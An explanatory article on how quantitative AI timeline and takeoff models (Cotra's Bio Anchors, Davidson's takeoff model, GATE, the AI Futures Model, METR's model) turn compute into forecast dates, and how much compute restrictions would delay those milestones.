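# What quantitative AI timeline and takeoff models predict about restricting compute

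## How do these models turn compute into a date?

AI timeline models forecast when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of a team of programmers. Takeoff models forecast how quickly AI will then go from partly automating cognitive work to far exceeding humans, a period called the takeoff. Most of the quantitative models use computing power, or compute, as a main input. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs, or in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Because compute is an input, anyone can change its value to estimate how much later a milestone would arrive if governments capped compute, cut it, made it more expensive or kept it out of one country.

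The models share most of their structure but give very different answers, largely because they differ in how strongly software progress depends on the supply of chips.

### Effective compute

A developer splits its compute between several uses. Training compute goes into the long calculation that produces a model, and experiment compute goes into testing research ideas. Much of the rest serves users. Progress also comes from software efficiency, meaning how much capability a unit of compute yields with the algorithms of the day. If $C$ is training compute and $S$ is software efficiency, their product is effective compute:

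$$E = C \times S$$

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) gives the example that one operation run with 2025 software may be worth ten run with 2020 software. The framework assumes that better algorithms only make compute go further and never add a new kind of ability, so enough compute could have produced very advanced AI even with old methods. This is a strong assumption, and all the arithmetic below depends on it.

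Both factors grow quickly. Frontier training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Software progress is harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on one scale, gives somewhat higher estimates than earlier work. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten, and better training data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

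The multiplication itself is also in doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain (on a log scale, at 2023 compute levels) to one design change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer. The size of such gains depends on the scale of the training run, which would make $S$ partly a function of $C$, so freezing one would affect the other.

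### From effective compute to a milestone

An amount of effective compute means little until it is linked to an ability. Davidson's best guess is that AI would need $10^{32}$ effective FLOP, measured in 2020 software, to perform 20% of cognitive tasks weighted by economic value, and $10^{36}$ to perform all of them. The evidence for this gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is thin. It comes from how ability varies with brain size and how much successive language models have improved, and Davidson allows for a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude.

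Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, keeps automation at its starting level until effective compute comes within a set number of orders of magnitude of the amount needed for full automation. After that, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates an equal additional share of tasks. If the set number is four, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks AI could not do at the start.

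*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses an S-shaped curve for the same purpose. Thomas Kwa wrote the note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. His range for the curve's steepness implies that effective compute must grow by a factor of about 4.5 to 67 to raise the automated share of AI research from 50% to 73%. The curve approaches 100% automation but never reaches it.

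The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a benchmark instead. METR tracks the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. The model extrapolates this "time horizon" to the length at which the group thinks AI could replace a leading developer's whole coding staff. The group calls such a system an Automated Coder (AC).

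Modellers then divide the remaining distance to the milestone, in orders of magnitude, by the yearly growth of effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the milestone is four orders of magnitude away, the wait is four years. They repeat the calculation many times with parameters drawn from ranges, and report the spread of dates. Restricting compute changes how fast effective compute grows but not how much is needed to reach the milestone.

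### The research law

If software improved on a fixed schedule, the effect of a compute limit would be easy to work out. The recent models instead let software depend on research, through a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the production of ideas and that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI. The growth rate of software efficiency equals research effort divided by a difficulty term, and the difficulty rises with the efficiency already reached:

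$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

Here $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous: it comes from research inside the model, but it fades unless the inputs to research keep growing. Hold $R$ constant and a growth rate of $g$ falls to half after $1/(\beta g)$ years, then keeps falling. Let $R$ grow steadily and software growth settles at the growth rate of $R$ divided by $\beta$. (The returns to software research, $r$, the number of times $S$ doubles when cumulative research input doubles, equal $1/\beta$ if $R$ measures the input.)

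Effort has ingredients of its own. In METR's version they are labour and compute:

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

$L$ is human labour and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. When AI handles half the tasks, people move to the other half, and the labour on each remaining task doubles. This feedback loop makes forecasts accelerate. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much labour and compute contribute, and METR assigns compute 65% to 88% of their sum.

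Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insight, ideas that work only at large scale, and experimentation. The last two need hardware, so finding better algorithms may take many chips. That would explain why algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in fields as different as chess engines and logic solvers, though the essay treats the conclusion as speculative.

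So compute appears twice, once in $E = C \times S$ and once inside $R$.

### What a restriction changes in the equations

Policies that sound alike can affect different parts of these models. A level cut divides the available compute by some factor at once. If a developer loses half its compute and $\zeta$ is 0.7, research effort drops by a factor of about 1.6 and software progress slows immediately. The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* argues that a cut reduces the operations a developer can perform from now on but doesn't take back those already spent. Halving $C$ in $E = C \times S$ therefore understates effective compute, because it treats the developer's best model as if it had lost half its training. Leaving $C$ at its old value overstates effective compute, because each new algorithm then upgrades training runs that finished years ago. The post instead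 adds up effective compute as the developer spends it, so that $dE/dt = T \times S$, where $T$ is the current rate of training operations.

A growth stop leaves existing compute in place but prevents any more from being added. In the equations, $C$ stays constant and effective compute rises only through $S$. Research effort also loses the boost from growing compute, so software growth slows gradually over the following years. Comparisons between results need to account for how each model defines $C$, however. If $C$ is cumulative operations, it keeps rising for some time after the chip count stops growing, because the existing chips keep running.

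In Davidson's model, compute $C$ is operations per dollar times dollars spent, so a spending ceiling still lets compute grow as chips improve. Epoch AI currently puts that improvement at 1.49x a year. Even without any policy, Davidson's model caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world output. *GATE* limits spending more softly, by making the cost of adding compute rise more than quadratically with the speed of the expansion.

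Capping a single training run limits $C$ in the first equation but not $R$, so software research continues at full speed and the cap becomes less effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which software efficiency improves 3x a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Developers can also use more compute for inference, the running of a finished model. In one of *GATE*'s examples, using a hundred times more inference compute on a task substitutes for ten times more training compute, though this substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude.

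A limit on the share of compute used for R&D (experiments, AI researchers and final training together) lowers $C$ in both equations once, and $C$ then grows with total compute again. The limit also stops a developer from taking chips from other work to run a bigger training run without waiting for new ones. Many chips could be moved this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100e, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 17.1 million in the world at the end of 2025.

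To model a smaller national share of compute, the modeller needs a separate copy of the equations for each country, each with its own $C$ and $R$. The modeller also has to decide whether software stays in the country that developed it or leaks to others. If it leaks freely, the country with fewer chips falls behind only in $C$.

### A worked example

Suppose compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 2.5x, which are round numbers close to the measured rates. Effective compute then grows 10x a year, or one order of magnitude, with 0.6 orders of magnitude coming from compute and 0.4 from software. If compute stops growing, only the 0.4 from software remains, so progress is 2.5 times slower. If software growth also halves, to 0.2 orders of magnitude or about 1.6x a year, progress is 5 times slower. These ratios are slowdown factors, meaning the time between two milestones with the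 restriction divided by the time without it. The table applies them to Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude and adds a case where spending is frozen but chips keep improving at Epoch AI's rate.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years to cross four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4x | 2.5x | 10x | 4 |
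| Spending frozen | 1.49x | 2.5x | 3.7x | 7 |
| Compute frozen | none | 2.5x | 2.5x | 10 |
| Compute frozen, software growth halved | none | 1.6x | 1.6x | 20 |

The response of software alone accounts for ten years of the difference between the best and worst cases, and the halving was an arbitrary choice. METR's inputs suggest a larger slowdown in the long run. Until 2029, its labour input doubles each year and its compute grows 2.6x, so compute accounts for roughly 70% to 90% of the growth in research effort, before counting any labour that automation adds. Without compute growth, software growth would eventually fall by about that much. The decline would be gradual. With $\beta$ at 0.65, the middle of METR's range, and effort held constant, the 2.5x annual rate of software growth takes about 1.7 years to halve. Automation would also counteract the slowdown.

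*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts one of the largest slowdowns from restricting compute. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and stopping compute growth entirely would stop progress.

The starting split between compute and software also matters, though less. Compute limits slow progress less when software is improving faster. If training compute is growing 5x a year, freezing it while leaving software unaffected slows progress by a factor of 3.3 when software growth is at the low end of the safety report's range, and by a factor of 1.9 at the high end.

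### Where the models come from

The first of the modern models was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report (Bio Anchors), which estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and forecast when a developer would have that much. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's estimates of the training requirement and added the research law, with AI doing a growing part of the research. Its median year for AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Davidson's figure for Bio Anchors. *GATE*, published in March 2025, puts similar calculations inside a model of the whole economy, which also calculates how much is spent on chips.

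The timeline model for AI 2027, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead extrapolated METR's time horizons. It treated labour as the only input to software research and made no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, so a limit on experiment compute could not have slowed software progress in that model. The group's AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines the two approaches by keeping the time horizons and adding experiment compute and the research law. With median parameters, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and AI Futures Project attributes about one of those five years to experiment compute.

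METR's February 2026 note presents a simpler model based on the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa expects any reasonable model of this type to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

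## How far does less spending delay a forecast based on the human brain?

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before Cotra did. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when a machine would match the brain's operations per second, and predicted human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts. Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution.

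A tenfold cut in spending delays the forecast date by about four years under Cotra's parameters. The delay is closer to one year under the growth rates that researchers have measured since 2020.

### The compute requirement

For most of the estimates, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. $P$ is its number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. $K$ and $\alpha$ describe how the amount of training data needed grows with $P$. Cotra put $F$ at about $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and $P$ at about $3 \times 10^{14}$, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

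$H$, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The requirement is proportional to $H$, so raising $H$ from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million.

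Cotra also estimated the computation in a human lifetime and in all of animal evolution, and gave each hypothesis a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the hypotheses as follows.

| Anchor | Central estimate of training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
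| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution: all computation since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| All of the above are far too low | none given | 10% |

### The compute a developer can afford

Cotra compared this distribution with the effective compute of the largest affordable training run in each year, which is the product of dollars spent, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, all three follow logistic curves, growing exponentially at first and leveling off later.

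In Cotra's forecast, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a total gain of one to five orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest run doubles about every two years, from \$1 billion in 2025 to \$100 billion by 2040. It can't exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow 3% a year. She set that ceiling by looking at the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

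With these inputs, the probability that a developer could afford a transformative model was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Reading a restriction into the parameters

Cotra did not model any policy. A reader's comment under Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) quotes the report as leaving out "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". The commenter considered this a serious omission, arguing that governments can control chip factories fairly easily and that a 20-year regulatory delay would matter more than most of what the report did estimate. But several policies correspond directly to the report's parameters. A spending cap lowers the spending ceiling, a tax on chips lowers FLOP per dollar, and limits on chip manufacturing could lengthen the 2.5-year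 halving time.

Suppose governments lowered the ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%. Nothing would change until the mid-2030s, when spending on Cotra's path first reaches about \$30 billion. The shortfall would then widen until the early 2040s, when unrestricted spending would have hit its own ceiling, and from then on it would stay at a factor of ten. Almost all further growth in effective compute would come from hardware and algorithms. If each doubles every 2.5 years, the yearly growth is

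$$\frac{2 \log_{10} 2}{2.5} \approx 0.24 \text{ orders of magnitude}$$

At 0.24 orders of magnitude per year, making up one lost order of magnitude takes about 4.2 years, or 3.9 counting GDP growth. This moves the median from 2052 to about 2056. By the same calculation, a tax that doubled the price of chips would delay the median by 15 months.

Slower hardware progress, by contrast, causes a delay that keeps growing. If the price of compute halved every five years instead of every 2.5, effective compute would grow by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, and any remaining increase would take a third longer.

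For the highest anchors, the delay may be permanent. Cotra's hardware and spending limits imply that the largest training run affordable in 2100 would use around $3 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP, assuming US output of \$21 trillion in 2020. The evolution anchor would still need $10^{36}$ FLOP after five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Part of the distribution of compute requirements therefore already exceeds the largest affordable run, and a lower spending limit would increase that part.

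Cotra's later forecast also depended on spending growth. In the *Two-year update* she moved her median to 2040, mainly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to have a transformative effect. Her probabilities rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only one point a year in the following decade. When readers questioned this slowdown, Cotra answered that developers could not keep raising spending so quickly into the 2040s and 2050s, and that the chance of success would rise more slowly once spending growth slowed, though she wasn't sure of the curve's exact shape. On this reasoning, an early spending freeze would make the slower rise begin sooner.

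### Forecasters' estimates in Cotra's model

The closest thing to a published test of lower spending is Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, though it did not study restrictions. It uses forecasts from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks between June and October 2022. Some questions covered chip prices, the cost of the largest AI training run and algorithmic progress. Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's spreadsheet and kept Cotra's distribution of required compute.

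| Input | Cotra (for 2025 onwards) | Superforecasters (for 2024 onwards) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ | $7 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | \$1 billion | \$35 million |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

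The probability of affording a transformative model by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the probability by 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. The median year moved from 2050 to about 2090. The median was about 2065 when Hadshar set every input to the end of the forecasters' range most favourable to AI, and after 2100 with every input at the opposite end. The doubling time of spending made the largest difference.

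The substitution lowers the starting level of compute and slows its growth. Multiplying the starting values gives the superforecasters' largest run about 150 times less compute than Cotra's, and physical compute then doubles every 2.8 years instead of every 1.25. A restriction that held spending and chip prices to the superforecasters' paths would delay Cotra's forecast by at least as much as the substitution does, because the substitution also includes their faster algorithmic progress, which offsets some of the lost compute.

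The inputs behind this forty-year delay have proved inaccurate. They imply that the largest run in 2050 would cost about \$300 million. Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at \$61 million, already above the forecast for 2024, and at recent growth rates spending would have passed \$300 million in 2025. One tournament team noted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data on chip prices. The superforecasters also did not believe the model's result. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave 35%. The delay also depends on transformative AI requiring a lot of compute. If the true requirement is near the bottom of Cotra's distribution, even these inputs allow very short timelines.

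### What happened after 2020

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that spending has grown and compute prices have fallen about as fast as Cotra expected. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured figure is about 200%, which is a tripling each year.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She used a longer halving time because she expected progress on a general task to be slower than on a narrow benchmark. Astral Codex Ten argues that the benchmark was easy, with little room left for improvement, and that efficiency at the frontier improves much faster.

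Effective compute has grown about 10.7x a year, while Cotra's growth rates combine to roughly 2.5x a year even during the spending boom. With faster growth, a cut that lowers the level of spending but not its growth rate causes a shorter delay, because a developer makes up the lost compute sooner.

| Growth rates | Effective compute growth per year | Delay from a tenfold cut | Delay from doubled chip prices |
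|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, spending at its ceiling | 1.7x | 4.2 years | 15 months |
| Cotra's, spending doubling every two years | 2.5x | 2.6 years | 9 months |
| Cotra's hardware, measured software, spending at its ceiling | 4x | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| All as measured | 10.7x | 1 year | 3.5 months |

The estimated effect of a spending freeze looks more robust, at least as a ratio. At Cotra's rates, a freeze slows progress by a factor of 1.6. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of Davidson's model with newer data, reports that each year spending grows about 2.5x, hardware improves by 35% to 60% and software improves by 3x. At those rates, a freeze also slows progress by a factor of about 1.6, because spending supplies around 40% of the growth in both cases. The delay in years still differs a lot, since crossing five orders of magnitude would take 21 years instead of 13 at Cotra's rates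 and roughly 8 instead of 5 at the newer ones.

### The same structure with a nearer date

In 2023 Epoch AI built an interactive model that multiplies the same three factors but bases the compute requirement on language models instead of the brain. Its method, the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow. The lower the error, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI estimates how much compute a model would need to make its writing hard to tell from an expert's over about the length of a scientific paper, since it thinks AI able to do this could probably transform research. Because another method may need less compute, it treats this estimate as a soft upper bound and shifts its distribution for the requirement downwards.

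The median date is 2029, and the probability is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Spending again has a ceiling, this time a share of world output with an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46%. If $v$ is what developers would otherwise spend and $l$ is the ceiling, actual spending is

$$l\,(1 - e^{-v/l})$$

Far below the ceiling, this is almost equal to $v$, so lowering the ceiling does little. The median ceiling is about \$165 billion. If spending grows 2.5x a year from \$61 million in 2023, it reaches about \$15 billion in 2029. Cutting the ceiling tenfold would reduce 2029 spending by a factor of only 1.45, which is a delay of around two months if effective compute grows about tenfold a year. In simulations where the requirement is much higher, spending gets close to the ceiling, and the cut reduces it by nearly the full factor of ten. Lowering the ceiling therefore mostly lengthens timelines that were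 already long, whereas an immediate tenfold cut in spending would also lengthen short ones.

### Software on a fixed schedule

All these delays depend on the assumption that algorithmic progress is exogenous, meaning that nothing in the model can change it. Cotra's halving times stay the same whether developers spend \$1 billion or \$100 billion, and in Epoch AI's model, algorithms improve at a rate drawn once for each simulation. So in both models, a restriction could remove nine tenths of the chips without slowing algorithmic progress.

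If software progress needs compute for experiments, the true delay is longer. In the example with spending at its ceiling, a tenfold cut made ten years before the milestone was due delays it by 4.2 years if software progress is unaffected. If the cut also makes software efficiency double every five years instead of every 2.5, the delay grows to about nine years.

The model may also overstate the delay, because it covers only one route to transformative AI, which is training a single very large model with improved versions of 2020 methods. Cotra thought it underestimated the probability of transformative AI by distant dates, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then. A restriction would give them more time and a stronger reason to look for those routes.

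## What does a compute limit do in the Full Takeoff Model?

Unlike Cotra's forecast, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model makes software progress depend on research, which AI gradually automates. A compute limit can therefore slow software progress too, and it can both delay the takeoff and lengthen it.

Davidson didn't build the model to study restrictions, and the summary that Open Philanthropy published reports no run with an explicit cap on compute, so readers have to estimate the effect from the model's parameters. In a simple calculation, freezing spending during the takeoff lengthens it from 2.7 years to 3.5. The model's feedback loops could make the takeoff much longer.

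### What counts as takeoff

In this model, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate every one. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes to their work within a year and would profit from doing so. There must also be enough compute to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the tasks.

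The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson chose it because a single success such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. AI at the 20% level could add about \$10 trillion a year to world output.

Davidson set the requirement for full automation at $10^{36}$ FLOP, one order of magnitude above Cotra's median for transformative AI, because automating every task is harder. Between the 20% milestone and full automation, each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks than the one before. Davidson's best guess for the gap between the two milestones is four orders of magnitude, but this depends partly on the requirement for full automation. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses a gap of two to three orders of magnitude if full automation needs only $10^{30}$ FLOP, and five to six if it needs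 $10^{38}$ or more.

With every parameter at its best guess, takeoff lasts about five years. Davidson and Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn from ranges, and the median takeoff was 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median is shorter than the best guess partly because they threw out parameter draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which narrowed the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow AI research to be easier to automate than other work.

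Davidson adjusts for what the model leaves out and arrives at a median of three years. This estimate assumes ordinary testing and gradual deployment, but not an unusually large effort to slow down.

### Where a restriction enters

As in Cotra's forecast, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Davidson splits spending into world spending on chips and the share of the world's compute that goes into that run. All of these grow faster after what Davidson calls "wake up", when companies and governments grasp how much advanced AI is worth. In the best-guess scenario, this happens once AI could automate about 6% of tasks.

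Several policies have a natural counterpart among the parameters.

| Restriction | Parameter | Best guess after "wake up", with no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip production | Growth of world spending on chips | About 25% a year |
| Cap on the size of one training run | Share of world compute in the largest run | Rises quickly to about 10% |
| Spending ceiling | Largest run as a share of world output | At most about 1% |
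| Limit on chip research | Growth of hardware research spending | About 19% a year |
| Limit on compute for R&D | Share of world compute that runs AI software researchers | 10% to 20% |

Davidson calls the figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The growth rate for chip production, for example, is an average of three rough analogies: the revenue growth of TSMC, the leading contract chip manufacturer; the growth of munitions output in the Second World War; and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. The documents are also inconsistent about how fast the share of compute used in one training run would rise. The summary gives a threefold increase per year, but the growth rate printed beside it works out to a doubling.

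A simplified version of the model, in which AI doesn't yet speed anything up, gives a rough estimate of what each limit does. Effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and developers gain one more order of magnitude by moving a larger share of the world's chips into a single run. That leaves three of the gap's four orders of magnitude, which take 7.5 years to cross (Davidson rounds to eight). If the share of chips in one run could not rise, all four would remain and the crossing would take ten years. Stopping the growth of chip production would slow effective compute growth to about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and the crossing would also take about ten years.

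A spending ceiling has less effect than one might expect, because in most simulations AI reaches full automation before the largest training run costs 1% of world output. Spending in those simulations would never reach a somewhat lower ceiling.

Limits on chip research work very slowly. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research spending doubles FLOP per dollar about 5.2 times, which is a high return. But cumulative spending already includes decades of research, so when annual spending starts to grow faster, FLOP per dollar takes more than ten years to reach its full new growth rate. Blocking that increase in spending would therefore slow progress only a little in the first few years, and the whole takeoff may happen in that time.

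Production limits also take time to have their full effect, because the model adds each year's new chips to an existing stock. Davidson assumes this stock is twice annual production. If a government halved production, the world would have only a sixth less compute after one year than without the limit.

The model can represent only some policies. It treats the world as one economy, so it can't simulate denying chips to one country. It doesn't separate AI chips from the processors in phones and laptops, which Davidson lists as a weakness. It also leaves out the effect of demand on chip prices, so users have to model a tax as a one-off fall in FLOP per dollar.

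### What the published results say about compute

The closest thing to a published result for a spending limit is Davidson's comparison of his model with Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest training run grows only 3% a year once it reaches about \$200 billion, while in Davidson's model it keeps doubling about every three years. Open Philanthropy's summary attributes about two years of the difference to this faster spending, and about six years to AI speeding up research and economic growth before full automation. A policy that held spending to Cotra's path would thus delay full automation by roughly two years.

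The sensitivity analysis in the summary moves each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value and ranks the parameters by their effect on takeoff length, but it doesn't give each effect in years. The training requirement has the largest effect, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the returns to software research. The next three are how much easier research is to automate than other work, how much the tasks that AI can't do hold back research, and how far longer thinking can replace training. The growth of spending, the supply of chips and the returns to hardware research are not among the seven parameters listed.

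This is some evidence that moderate changes in compute supply matter less than the properties of AI itself. It is much weaker evidence about a strict cap, because the analysis varies each parameter only within the range Davidson found plausible without a cap. Davidson would be surprised if chip production grew by less than 10% a year, and a growth stop would reduce that growth to zero. Users can test a particular restriction most directly by entering their own values on the model's interactive site and rerunning the model.

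The seventh parameter matters for caps on training runs because developers can replace some training with inference compute, which a cap on training alone would not restrict. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this substitution could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including it in the model brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

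### A first-order example

A set of slides on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives simpler numbers that make it easy to calculate the effect of a restriction by hand. The gap is 3.5 orders of magnitude. During takeoff, effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, of which 0.3 comes from spending, 0.2 from cheaper hardware and 0.8 from better algorithms. Removing these sources one at a time gives the following results.

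| Case | Growth per year, in orders of magnitude | Years to cross the gap | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Spending frozen | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Spending and hardware frozen | 0.8 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

A complete halt to compute growth adds less than two years here, because algorithms supply more than 60% of the growth.

The same freeze would have slowed progress more if it had come earlier. Over the decade before the slides, spending supplied 0.5 of the 1.0 orders of magnitude gained each year, hardware 0.1 and algorithms 0.4. At those rates, freezing spending would halve the speed of progress, whereas freezing it during takeoff reduces the speed by less than a quarter. The effect is smaller during takeoff because, in the slides' forecast, AI has doubled the pace of both hardware and algorithms by then, while spending growth has slowed as developers reach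 the limits of their budgets and the world's supply of chips.

Cutting compute once has a different effect from freezing it. If every developer lost 90% of its compute before takeoff began, and compute then kept growing tenfold a year as before, both milestones would come about a year later and takeoff would last about as long. The same cut in the middle of takeoff would lengthen it by about nine months. These estimates, like those in the table, assume that algorithms improve just as fast with less compute.

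### Why the feedback loops enlarge the effect

In the table, algorithms contribute 0.8 orders of magnitude a year regardless of how much compute there is. That is twice the historical rate, only because AI has begun to speed up research. If spending and hardware were frozen and a restriction somehow undid all of this speed-up, growth would fall to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and the crossing would take almost nine years.

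Even if a restriction leaves AI's help intact, more of the progress has to come from software. Without a restriction, algorithms supply about 2.2 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude. With spending frozen they must supply 2.8, and with hardware frozen as well they must supply all 3.5. Each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the last. At Davidson's estimate for the returns to software research, $r = 1.25$, the developer would need about three times as much cumulative research with spending frozen as with no restriction, and about twelve times as much with hardware frozen too. The table allows extra time for this research but assumes that the research doesn't slow down.

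Research itself also depends on compute. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly input to software research is

$$I = L^{1-f} \, C^{f}$$

where $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is the effective compute that runs AI researchers and $f$ is the share of tasks that AI has automated. Better software raises $C$, which produces more research and better software again. If $f$ stays fixed for long enough, the growth rate of software settles at

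$$g_S = \frac{r\left[(1-f)\,g_L + f\,g_P\right]}{1 - rf}$$

where $g_L$ is the growth rate of human research labour and $g_P$ is that of physical compute. Slower growth in physical compute now counts twice, once directly in the size of the training run and once through $g_S$. The total loss of growth in effective compute is the direct loss multiplied by $1/(1-rf)$. With a quarter of tasks automated, that multiplier is about 1.5. With half of them automated, it is about 2.7.

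We can apply the half-automated case to the example from the slides. Davidson expects inputs to software research to grow at a rate equivalent to 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. With physical compute growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, software growth settles at about 1.0, slightly above the 0.8 in the slides, and the crossing takes 2.3 years. If spending stops growing, software growth falls to about 0.5 and the crossing takes about five years. The slowdown factor is 2.1, compared with 1.3 when software progress doesn't depend on compute. If hardware also stops improving, software growth eventually falls by more than four fifths.

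These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Software growth depends on cumulative research, so its rate would take time to settle, and a takeoff of a few years might end first. AI would also keep automating tasks during the takeoff, which would strengthen the loop. The full model adds bottlenecks that weaken the loop, because tasks that only people can do hold back research however many AI workers there are.

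Those bottlenecks affect how much a compute cut would slow research. When AI automates half of research tasks, the model multiplies research output by at least two, and by up to eight if AI workers are unlimited. Less compute moves the multiplier towards two, but the model has a huge surplus of AI workers. Davidson calculates that by the time a developer can afford a training run of $10^{36}$ FLOP, the world could run the equivalent of about ten trillion human workers, while software research for leading AI systems employs tens of thousands of people. A tenfold cut would still leave the equivalent of a trillion. Compute limits in this model therefore act mostly through the size of the largest training run and through experiments, which the model treats as research tasks that only physical compute can do.

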